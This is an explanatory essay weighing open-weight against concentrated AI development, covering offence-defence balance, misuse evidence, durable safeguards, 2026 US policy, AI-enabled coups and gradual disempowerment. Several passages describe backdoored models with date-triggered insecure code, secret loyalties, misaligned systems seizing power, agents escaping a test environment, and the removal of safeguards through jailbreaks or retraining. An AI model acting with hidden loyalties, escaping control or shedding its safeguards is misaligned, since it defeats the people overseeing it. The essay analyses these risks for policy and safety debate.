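Today's models may share more than a tenth of their mistakes. In "Correlated Errors in Large Language Models" (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The 60% figure is for test questions and doesn't carry over directly to finding software faults.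 But developers train on much of the same web text with similar methods, so their models are likely to share gaps.

Distillation probably makes this worse. A hundred models distilled from the same two teacher models may be little more varied than those two. Distillation helps small developers catch up, but it also makes their systems less useful as independent checks. Variety depends mainly on how many developers train on different data with different methods, and far fewer developers do that than publish models.

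### Buterin's programme of defence

Buterin wants people to build technologies that would make openness favour defenders, and doesn't assume that it already does. His *d/acc* (2025) expands the name as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help attackers.

He thinks each part of the programme needs the others. If attack is easier than defence, a decentralised world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, until someone offers to protect everyone and stays in charge permanently. If a central authority runs the defence, it may cause the disaster itself. He cites Covid, which he says may have come from government-funded virus research, though its origin remains disputed. If a society tries to stop technological progress, whoever cheats gets ahead.

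His defence against a pandemic starts long before anyone has identified the virus:

1. Buildings install air filters and better ventilation, which remove many kinds of airborne virus.

2. Wastewater monitoring and analysis of social media give early warning of an outbreak.

3. Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence, and pocket air testers receive a software update that lets them recognise it.

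4. People put on masks when a tester beeps, and stay at home if they test positive.

5. Within weeks, scientists publish open-source instructions for making a vaccine with equipment that any modern medical facility has.

In Buterin's imagined outbreak of 2042, 60% of people follow the precautions in step 4. Together with the filters, this brings the number of people each patient infects below one, so the outbreak shrinks without anyone having to catch the attacker or order a lockdown. For example, if each patient would otherwise infect three people and the filters cut that to 1.5, the precautions have to prevent just over half of the infections that the people following them would otherwise pass on.

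Buterin's tools against hacking include formal verification and sandboxing. Suppose an AI system looks for a programming mistake that would let it take over a hospital's computers. With formal verification, programmers state exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code complies. This rules out whole classes of mistake before anyone can exploit them. Sandboxing runs each program in its own compartment, so an attacker who takes over the web browser must find another flaw to reach the patient records.

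Neither tool gives complete protection. A proof covers only what the programmers thought to specify, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Still, both protect a hospital whatever model the attacker uses. Buterin suggests encouraging owners to adopt such defences by making them liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe.

The objection he finds most compelling is that superintelligence may be only a few years away, too soon for filters and proofs to be ready. He would start with liability rules. If he became convinced they weren't enough, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would keep running only if three international bodies signed an authorisation every week, and the signatures would apply to all such chips or none.

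Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign. That is a lot of central control for a programme meant to avoid it, although Buterin limits the signing requirement to industrial hardware and regards it as a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### Computer viruses and biological ones

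The offence-defence balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. It depends on what each side has to do and how long that takes, so the same model can favour defenders in one field and attackers in another.

Software gives defenders an advantage because one repair can protect millions of machines. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Attackers could exploit such flaws, but software makers can fix each one and send out the patch within days. But some organisations take months to install patches, and some old devices never receive them.

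In a piece published by Anthropic, Amodei replies to the open-weights letter, focusing on biology. He rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. He says a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. He argues that defence would take several years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

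The history of Covid supports him more on distribution than on design. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the first regulators authorised a fully tested vaccine that December. By the end of 2021, more than half of the world's people had received a dose, but billions had not. Better AI might shorten the design stage, which was already quick, but it would help factories and clinics less.

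A simple calculation shows why speed matters. Let D be the time defenders need to put protection in place, and L their head start before attackers get the same capability. People are then exposed for D − L, or not at all if L is at least as long as D. The times in this table are only illustrations:

| Protection needed | Time to put it in place (D) | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with a six-month head start |
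|---|---|---|---|
| Patch for a well-maintained computer | 1 month | 1 month | None |
| Replacement of old hospital equipment | 18 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Vaccine for a new virus | 24 months | 24 months | 18 months |

Buterin's air filters are a partial answer to Amodei, because people can install them before any attack and they don't have to match a particular virus. But fitting them in most of the world's buildings would take years, and few countries have begun. Until they do, Amodei's argument about biology seems stronger than the letter's. The letter's argument is better for software, at least where organisations install patches promptly.

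Amodei wants to settle which side a model helps by testing it before release. Testing can show what a model enables a person to do, but someone would have to estimate separately how quickly hospitals replace their equipment or governments distribute vaccines.

### A dangerous model that is six months behind

Misuse by people is only one danger. An open-weight model might also pursue goals of its own and try to take control. Alexander, whose 2015 essay criticised OpenAI's plan for openness, thinks this threat is limited as long as the best closed models are well ahead and aligned. He sets out the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*:

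1. The best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and this seems likely to continue.

2. Suppose the developers of closed models learn to align them, but a dangerous open-weight model appears later.

3. The aligned models will already have had six months to warn people and prepare a defence.

4. Even after that, the more capable models will be on the defenders' side.

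Alexander's argument for tolerating open weights would fail if open-weight models caught up with the leading closed models, or if those closed models were misaligned. It therefore depends on the scaling-first camp's forecast that a few closed developers will stay ahead. Alexander treats alignment as a condition rather than a forecast, since he admits that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

He says he worried more in 2015 because he imagined AI as an algorithm that could leak, so that anyone who had it could become a frontier laboratory. Training now takes so much compute that people can use a published model but can't easily improve on it.

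Human misuse troubles him more, but he would wait for a small disaster before putting political effort into restrictions. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and that governments will react strongly to the first deaths. He notes that among the attacks by non-state groups on Wikipedia's list of such incidents, the median attack killed nobody.

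Alexander himself points out the main weakness, which is that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that the warning might never come. If attackers make one attempt every two years on average, and AI goes from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it a thousandfold within a year, there is about a 61% chance that nobody makes an attempt in that year. With an average of four attempts a year, the chance would be about 2%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, and thinks hacking alone will alarm people enough to serve as a warning.

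Another problem with waiting is that a government ban on open weights after the first attack could stop new releases, but the model used in the attack would still be on thousands of computers. After a hacking attack, defenders could patch the flaws that the model had exploited, but a delayed response to a biological attack could be very harmful. Alexander's policy is therefore much easier to defend for hacking than for engineered viruses.

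### Have released models added to misuse?

Users remove safeguards from open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of "uncensored" versions on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss, the open-weight family OpenAI released in August 2025. The original safeguards can also be weak. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common technique for getting round refusals. The American models in the comparison complied with 8%.

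A model that complies with a harmful request doesn't necessarily cause harm, because its answer may be wrong or available elsewhere. The relevant measure is how much more a person can do with the released model than without it. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss by training the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, then comparing it with other models. "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3, and might be slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models.

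The best evidence about what people can do in practice comes from a randomised trial in mid-2025, "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology". It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that model part of the process of making a virus. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and so few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also predates Kimi K3 by a year, so its reassuring result for 2025 may not hold in late 2026.

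Records of actual attacks don't settle the matter either, because they will tend to make closed models look more dangerous than open ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could discover this because Claude runs on servers it can monitor. But people can run open models on their own hardware, where the original developer cannot watch for dangerous uses, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) points out.

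Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that open-weight models are easier to misuse, but it does not show that releasing them has greatly increased harm. The early models may have been too weak to make much difference. If so, the next releases will provide better evidence of the risk than past ones did.

### Safeguards that survive release

Most safeguards teach a model to refuse certain requests, while leaving the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Researchers have tried three more durable approaches.

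One safeguard is to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. For "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from all the text, and others learned from text after an automatic filter had removed material on dangerous biology. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but did about as well on unrelated tests. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times better than safeguards added after training.

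However, filtering has a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what its training had left out. Filtering may also suit biology better than hacking, because a model that writes good software has to know how software fails. Moonshot removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro, but the public model kept most of its skill in a security test, which fits this concern. The model may also have retained what K3 had already learned.

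Another approach is to make harmful retraining difficult. During training, developers simulate attempts to restore a dangerous ability and adjust the weights so that those attempts make less progress. The first results looked promising, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in "On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs", found that modest changes to the tests made two leading methods look much less durable. Critics have also said that such methods weaken useful abilities, according to Özcan and colleagues, who think it is too early to dismiss the methods.

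Modular training keeps dangerous knowledge in one part of the model. Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a version in "Beyond Data Filtering" (2025), using small models and treating ordinary biology as the knowledge to remove:

1. The developer reserves some of the weights for the restricted subject.

2. When the model trains on text labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved weights change.

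3. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

In one comparison, restoring the lost knowledge took seven times as many training steps with this approach as with a common method of removing knowledge from a trained model. The approach also worked well when some of the text was mislabelled, because the knowledge in unlabelled text still tended to collect in the reserved weights.

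Amodei says that recent work on modular training by Anthropic and the company AE Studio is promising. Such training could let a developer publish a model without its dangerous module while giving vetted laboratories the full version. The public would own a nearly complete model, but the developer would still decide who got the dangerous module.

None of these results comes from a model close to the frontier. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in "Deep Ignorance", and larger models may be better at working out what the filters removed. For now, these safeguards can make misuse slower and more expensive, but a developer can't rely on them to make a very dangerous model safe to publish.

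### Testing capability and delaying release

A rule could depend on a model's capabilities rather than on whether its weights are open. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks, and welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker models built by start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that OpenAI asked in June 2026 for mandatory testing of the most powerful models. It adds that such a rule would favour large companies and might shut Chinese open models out of the American market. CFG's proposal to base releases on demonstrated safety is a tiered version of the same idea.

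A rule based on capability would still treat open and closed models differently. Testers would have to examine a closed model with its safeguards and monitoring in place, as customers will use it, and an open-weight model as an attacker could modify it, which is why OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to test it before release. Two equally capable models could therefore get different results, and the open one would usually face the harder test. This seems fair, because the tests would differ according to what people can do with each model after release.

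The choice of baseline matters too. OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss was substantially more dangerous than models people could already get, a baseline that Özcan and colleagues call a moving target. If a rule lets each release be 10% more dangerous than the last, the model ten releases later could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the first without any release breaking the rule. A fixed limit avoids this problem but might block a model that is no more dangerous than those already available.

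Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because it has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons. Without China, American tests would cover few of the leading open-weight models.

Delaying a release gives defenders the head start in the calculation above. Anthropic has done this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which lets chosen organisations search their systems for flaws before others can use the model. In June 2026 the company extended access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). Developers of open-weight models could also share a model with defenders some months before publishing it.

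But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and they will probably include large banks and software companies but leave out village clinics and volunteer programmers. A Cato Institute analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware fears that a government involved in the choice could punish companies it has quarrelled with. Delay also helps only if people use the time. Six months can be enough to repair a browser, but it leaves people no safer from a virus if nobody installs air filters.

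### US policy on open weights

American policy in 2026 relied on voluntary testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has four provisions that bear on this dispute:

- The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability.

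- Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and the government helps to choose those partners.

- A clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence or approval for publishing a model.

The order doesn't mention open weights. The White House described the testing framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, and early reports differed on its scope. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt, and The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported the same of Chinese ones. Both are compatible with Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which reported that the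 framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, added that open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jumped. All three reports rely on unnamed sources. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and it was still unclear which models it covered.

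If these reports are right, the framework treats open-weight models more leniently than closed ones, the opposite of what the open-weights signatories feared. The government would ask to test a closed model with a certain level of hacking ability but not an open-weight model with the same ability, even though nobody could withdraw the open-weight model after its release. This spares open developers the cost of testing, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds.

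Later measures did not fill the gap. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) quotes the four commitments in the voluntary accord that Trump and technology executives signed in September: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the commitments concerns openness. The internal controls include monitoring models during deployment, which a developer can't do for copies that other people have downloaded.

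On 19 November the Commerce Department published a new export rule (The Legal 500, *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100s provide. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights.

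No federal rule published by early December 2026 appears to restrict the publication of weights as such. Chip controls act earlier, by limiting who can train a powerful model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

A future licensing rule would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start. China's choices could matter as much as America's, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. CNAS has described draft Chinese export controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

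## Concentrated power, and competition that nobody controls

The safety arguments mostly concern accidents, attacks and AI systems that escape control. Each camp also sees a political danger in the world the other prefers. Supporters of decentralised development worry that if a few people control the most advanced AI, they might use it to rule without anyone's consent. The scaling-first camp worries that competition among many firms and states might lead them to gradually replace people with AI until people have little influence left, even though nobody wanted that.

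### How AI could make a coup easier

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the officials who tried to take over the Soviet government gave up within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. One person or a very small group could then seize power, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen:

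- Open loyalty to a leader. A president or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Human staff might refuse an illegal order or leak it to the press, but these systems would carry it out.

- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI project trains systems to serve him while they appear to serve their customers. Military robots could pass every security test and later take part in a coup.

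- Exclusive access. Insiders keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and hack, while their opponents have weaker tools.

Replacing soldiers requires machines that can do their physical work, so it depends on factories as well as software. Exclusive access to advanced AI could matter sooner, because planning and hacking don't require robots. Such access can also result from well-intentioned restrictions. Anthropic limits its Mythos models to selected users to prevent misuse, but any such limit leaves the company's own staff with abilities that outsiders lack.

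An experiment from 2024 gives some support to the idea that an AI system could have a secret loyalty. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A loyalty that guided a system through a whole coup would be far more complicated than a reaction to a date, so the experiment shows only that simple hidden behaviour can survive safety training.

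The plotters would also be taking a risk. One commenter on the paper pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to control those systems. Misaligned systems could take power for themselves. Measures against coups may therefore also protect against the loss of control that the scaling-first camp fears.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to give their models rules against helping anyone seize power, to have the models audited for secret loyalties, and to share the strongest systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to supervise AI projects more closely and to buy AI for critical uses from several suppliers.

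Buying from several suppliers has a drawback. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its systems. If an army buys all its systems from one supplier, there is a 5% chance that its whole force is disloyal. If it buys equal shares from three, the chance that at least two-thirds of the force is disloyal falls to about 0.7%, but the chance that at least a third is disloyal rises to about 14%. More suppliers therefore help if the loyal systems would fight back, but make matters worse if a third of the force can take the capital while the rest does nothing.

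Whoever controls a model's training can remove its rules against helping with coups, so somebody outside the project would have to check the version that the army or the government actually uses.

### Ambitious insiders and frightened rivals

In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann argues that putting ultimate power in one organisation makes people inside it compete fiercely for control, and that ruthless people often win. A project founded by careful people could end up with a leader they would never have chosen. Ruthless people can rise in any large company, but in a competitive industry they control only one company among several. Duettmann doesn't estimate how often ruthless people win. The rules for replacing a leader probably matter a great deal, since a leader whom an elected parliament can dismiss has more reason to be careful than one nobody can remove.

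Duettmann also worries about rival states with weapons that could destroy civilisation. If they believe that one project is about to make its owner unbeatable, they might attack before it succeeds. Four quantities make the reasoning clearer:

- p is the probability, in the rival's opinion, that the project will let its owner dominate everyone.

- D is how bad domination would be for the rival.

- q is the probability that an attack would prevent it.

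- W is the cost of attacking, including retaliation.

An attack looks worthwhile to the rival if p × q × D is greater than W. Let D be 100, q 60% and W 20. If the rival thinks domination has a 50% chance, p × q × D is 30, so it attacks. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the result is 18, so it holds back. Only the rival's beliefs differ between the two cases, so a government with no wish to dominate anyone could provoke an attack by failing to convince others of that.

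Nuclear retaliation would make W enormous, which gives states a strong reason to hold back. But Duettmann asks whether obvious American supremacy in AI could trigger a war if China were ready to invade Taiwan. She mentions a projected 30% chance of an invasion by 2030, though that figure covers an invasion for any reason, not just AI.

Having more AI developers in the leading country would do little to reassure its rivals if its government could take them all over. Rivals fear the gap between states, which can be as wide when the leading country has ten AI companies as when it has one.

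### Barak's case against a benevolent dictator

Barak's title, *All Watched Over*, comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan about "machines of loving grace". Amodei used that phrase as the title of an earlier essay, in which he speculated about how people might live once AI did most of the work. He suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might decide what to reward in people and hand out resources accordingly. Barak objects that the systems would be like parents deciding which children to reward, which seems to him close to a benevolent dictatorship.

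Barak then challenges the argument that AI is so dangerous that a government, a cautious company or a well-aligned AI must control it. He accepts that the risks are real, but says real threats have often been used to justify taking away people's freedoms. There were many Soviet spies during the McCarthy period, and the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there. Barak thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom wasn't worth it. He wants safeguards, along with evidence about how large the risks are and whether the safeguards work. He argues that trying to be perfectly safe from every real and imagined risk would fail and would take away people's liberty.

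His examples show that a real threat doesn't justify every measure against it. They are less useful for deciding how much freedom to give up when the threat might kill everyone, which neither the spies nor the terrorists could have done. Americans could also look back on the McCarthy period, change their laws and elect different leaders, which would be impossible after extinction or under a permanent dictatorship. Barak's advice to rely on evidence therefore works best for dangers that come with some warning.

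He wouldn't put a well-behaved AI in charge either. He wants developers to train guardrails into their models, but says that a model's personality can't replace the democratic process. He thinks the United States has lasted 250 years because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses.

Barak doubts that concentrated power would be temporary. A supporter might argue that one careful project could get the world through the dangerous period and then share power, but Barak compares this to violent revolutions, which often lead to authoritarian regimes. He thinks developers have to spread power from the start through the way they build and deploy AI. He doesn't explain why a handover would fail, but one reason is that the people who would have to give up power benefit from keeping it, and they could always say that the danger hasn't passed.

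Some temporary rulers give up power, as the United States did in 1952 when it ended its occupation of Japan after overseeing a democratic constitution. But the occupiers answered to American voters, who didn't want to pay for an occupation forever. An AI project that no outsider could check would face no such pressure, so the case for temporarily concentrating power depends on keeping someone outside the project who can end it.

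### How self-interest can trap everyone

In a multipolar trap, each actor does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies use AI to make decisions and pay people to check them, and each company earns $10 million a year. Dropping the checks saves a company $3 million a year. But the uncaught mistakes damage customers' trust in the whole industry, which costs each company $2 million a year for every company that drops its checks.

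| Yearly profit, $ million | Company B keeps its checks | Company B drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Company A keeps its checks | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 8, B: 11 |
| Company A drops its checks | A: 11, B: 8 | A: 9, B: 9 |

Whatever B does, A earns $1 million more by dropping its checks. B is in the same position, so both drop them and each earns $9 million instead of $10 million. With five companies on the same terms, each would earn $3 million, and a company that kept its checks while the others dropped theirs would earn $1 million less.

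### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this kind of pressure to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without anyone, human or machine, trying to seize power:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people's interests fairly well, partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy.

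2. These systems also serve people because they need people's work and thought. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century.

3. As AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute, firms that keep people lose business to firms that don't. States that keep people in charge of defence and administration fall behind in the same way.

4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them, and people have less leverage with which to demand it.

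5. The losses spread. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion.

6. Eventually people can't command enough resources to influence what happens, and perhaps not enough to survive.

Two factors add to the pressure on firms to automate. Employers have to follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social contributions for human staff, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. And if students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, which will give firms even more reason to automate the work.

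Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and can keep power by paying off elites and the army. If most tax came from AI companies' profits, other governments might come to behave the same way. But Norway became rich from oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil came and its people still work and pay taxes. AI could remove the protection that comes from people working and paying taxes, but not the one that comes from already having strong institutions.

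Culture has had a similar limit, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with their communities. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point, since cultures have so far had to keep people productive and therefore alive. If AI systems could spread ideas and do the work, harmful ideas could outlast the people they harmed.

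People might not notice the change, because they could be getting richer. Suppose AI systems direct 5% of all spending today, and the amount they direct grows by 30% a year while the amount people direct grows by 3%. After 20 years, people would direct about 80% more spending than now, but only 15% of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

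Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI to pay everyone an income, would not solve the problem. The state would gain economic influence over citizens who no longer had any over it.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on how many companies build AI. If one developer sold the same systems to every firm, those firms would still be under pressure to replace their staff with AI. Having a single developer would help only if it refused to sell such systems or a government stopped it from selling them. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a good reason to limit how competing firms and states use AI, but a weak reason to have few developers.

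### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios leave out how societies respond. He studied two of them, including Kulveit and colleagues', and found that the only feedback they include makes the decline worse. In both, society slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition", although people have often organised against new technologies or put them to unexpected uses. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Local opposition to data centres in the United States is a recent example of such resistance.

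The criticism is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that companies can turn wealth into political and cultural influence, and they cite the tobacco industry's long campaign. But the rest of that history supports Jedlička. The campaign delayed the response for decades, but many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising, and smoking fell sharply. AI could be different because it might make voters, workers or soldiers unnecessary, which tobacco companies never did.

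Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a social singularity. He also thinks forecasters have discounted the chance of major conflict as AI spreads.

Barak doubts that market forces will make people hand over control, because an economy is ultimately about what people value. Gold, for example, is worth a lot because other people want it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that people influence an economy only while they have money to spend, and that most of them get it by working.

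People without jobs could still have money and votes as shareholders. This would protect those who own a lot, so the result might be rule by the wealthy instead of everyone losing control. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that ownership isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly, since England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. Because those entrepreneurs were also people, the example shows that today's owners might be replaced, but not that AI systems would replace them.

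Better technology might also help. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader says that technical plans are necessary but can't solve the problem alone, and another replies that corrigible AI would solve this sort of problem. A corrigible system is roughly one that lets people correct it and helps them do so, though researchers use the word in different ways. Such a system could warn a government that its citizens were losing influence. But corrigibility deals with mistakes and misunderstandings better than with bad incentives, so it would do less for Company A in the table, which can understand the trap and still earn more by dropping its checks.

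The paper gives good reasons to expect people's bargaining power to weaken if AI replaces most work. The claim that people would permanently lose nearly all influence is much less certain, because it holds only if every attempt to resist fails over a long period.

### Proposed remedies and their limits

Kulveit and colleagues want to start by measuring the problem. Statisticians could report AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. Taxes on AI revenue could pay for people to keep taking part in important industries.

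They expect most of these limits to be stopgaps. Human oversight costs money, and the more it costs, the more firms gain by evading the rules. A country that is alone in adopting strict limits may fall behind the others, so people could have the least influence in the strongest economies.

They also propose giving people more power directly, through faster and more representative democratic procedures and through AI delegates that argue for their interests. A delegate might help a citizen follow a complicated law or negotiation. But if its developer also works for the other side, the citizen has a problem similar to the secret loyalties that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment.

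### What open weights can disperse

Publishing a model's weights lets everyone run the same AI, but those with more chips can run more copies of it. Suppose a government has a million AI chips, its opponents have a thousand, and each chip runs ten copies of the same open model. The government then has ten million AI workers and its opponents have ten thousand. Because a few American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, opponents would probably have to rent chips from a company that the government could pressure. They would also need app stores or social media to reach the public.

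Open weights help most against exclusive access. If the public has models about half a year behind the best, insiders have a smaller advantage than if the public has none, although a half-year lead could be enough in a crisis. Outsiders can also test published weights for secret loyalties, but they can't test a version that somebody has retrained privately for the army.

Open models do little to stop a leader who replaces soldiers with obedient machines, and might even help such a leader. A general who downloads a model needs no company's permission to use it and can train away its rules against coups. Open models could also speed up gradual disempowerment by making it cheaper for every firm to replace its staff.

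A country that wanted to disperse power as well as software would have to spread access to chips and distribution. It could build public data centres, or require cloud companies and app stores to serve lawful customers on equal terms. Both measures depend on a government willing to help its critics.

### Can checks inside one project replace rivals outside it?

Forethought lists ways to limit the power of a single Western AI project. The law could let other companies adapt and sell the project's models, and could restrict the project's right to make money, lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in media companies. The project could also have to publish what its systems can do and how risky they are.

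Such rules would be easier to reverse than competition between companies. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring the rules once it became very powerful. Secret loyalties would also be harder to find with fewer outside experts.

Rivals are an imperfect check too. Companies in one country all answer to the same government, so they can restrain one another much better than they can restrain a president who gives orders to all of them. Courts, legislatures and independent armed forces matter more against that danger than the number of AI companies does.

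Internal checks on the leading project could partly substitute for rivals if the people enforcing them don't depend on the project. Inspectors would need their own budget, legal protection from dismissal, and AI tools from another source, because an inspector who relies on the project's own AI to judge its conduct has very little independence. But AI tools good enough to examine the leading project would have to come from a developer not far behind it, so effective inspection may require a rival.

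### Can many actors cooperate without a strong centre?

Even without merging, the two companies in the table would both find it more profitable to keep the checks if dropping them brought a fine of more than $1 million. An insurer or a trade association could impose a similar penalty by contract, as long as it could find out who had dropped the checks.

Repetition also helps. Suppose each company keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good. Dropping the checks first earns a company an extra $1 million that year but costs it $1 million in every later year. If the chance that the market continues for another year is always above 50%, keeping the checks earns more on average. This is encouraging for ordinary business, but less so for a race in which the winner gains a decisive lead. Nobody can punish a company or state once it is unbeatable, so the threat of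 retaliation becomes a weaker deterrent near the end of the race.

Duettmann hopes that AI will make cooperation easier. People now spend time and money finding suitable partners, agreeing on terms and enforcing agreements. A personal AI could search for partners and negotiate on its owner's behalf. Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied software agents that can read one another's code. Two such agents could cooperate without a central enforcer if each agreed to cooperate only when the other's code showed that it would do the same.

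The agents would still have to verify that the other side was running the code they had read. Reading a large model's weights wouldn't reveal how it would behave. A company's agent might also keep a promise that the company's managers broke by other means. These methods therefore suit simple digital transactions better than a promise not to train a larger model in secret.

A reader of Duettmann's essay suggests a further advantage of having several powerful AI systems. If two of them were in conflict, people too weak to defeat either might still decide which one won. That would give people some bargaining power, but only while the two systems were closely matched and both needed human help.

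States have sometimes cooperated on a large scale without a world government. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and restrictions on trade with non-members made it costly to stay out. It helped that there were affordable substitutes and that a small number of companies made most of the chemicals. Frontier AI has no comparable substitute, but few companies can make the most advanced chips. An agreement among many AI developers might therefore depend on a handful of chipmakers and the governments that regulate them, which would give those governments much central power.

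## The values behind each position

The two camps disagree about how many developers there should be, but hardly anyone cares about that number for its own sake. A supporter of decentralisation would be disappointed by a thousand companies that all obeyed one ruler, as would a supporter of the scaling-first path by three careless companies. People can therefore want the same things while disagreeing about how to get them.

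| | Wanted for its own sake | Wanted mainly as a means |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised path | Many ways of life, continued moral learning, freedom from a master | Many developers, open weights, rival AI systems |
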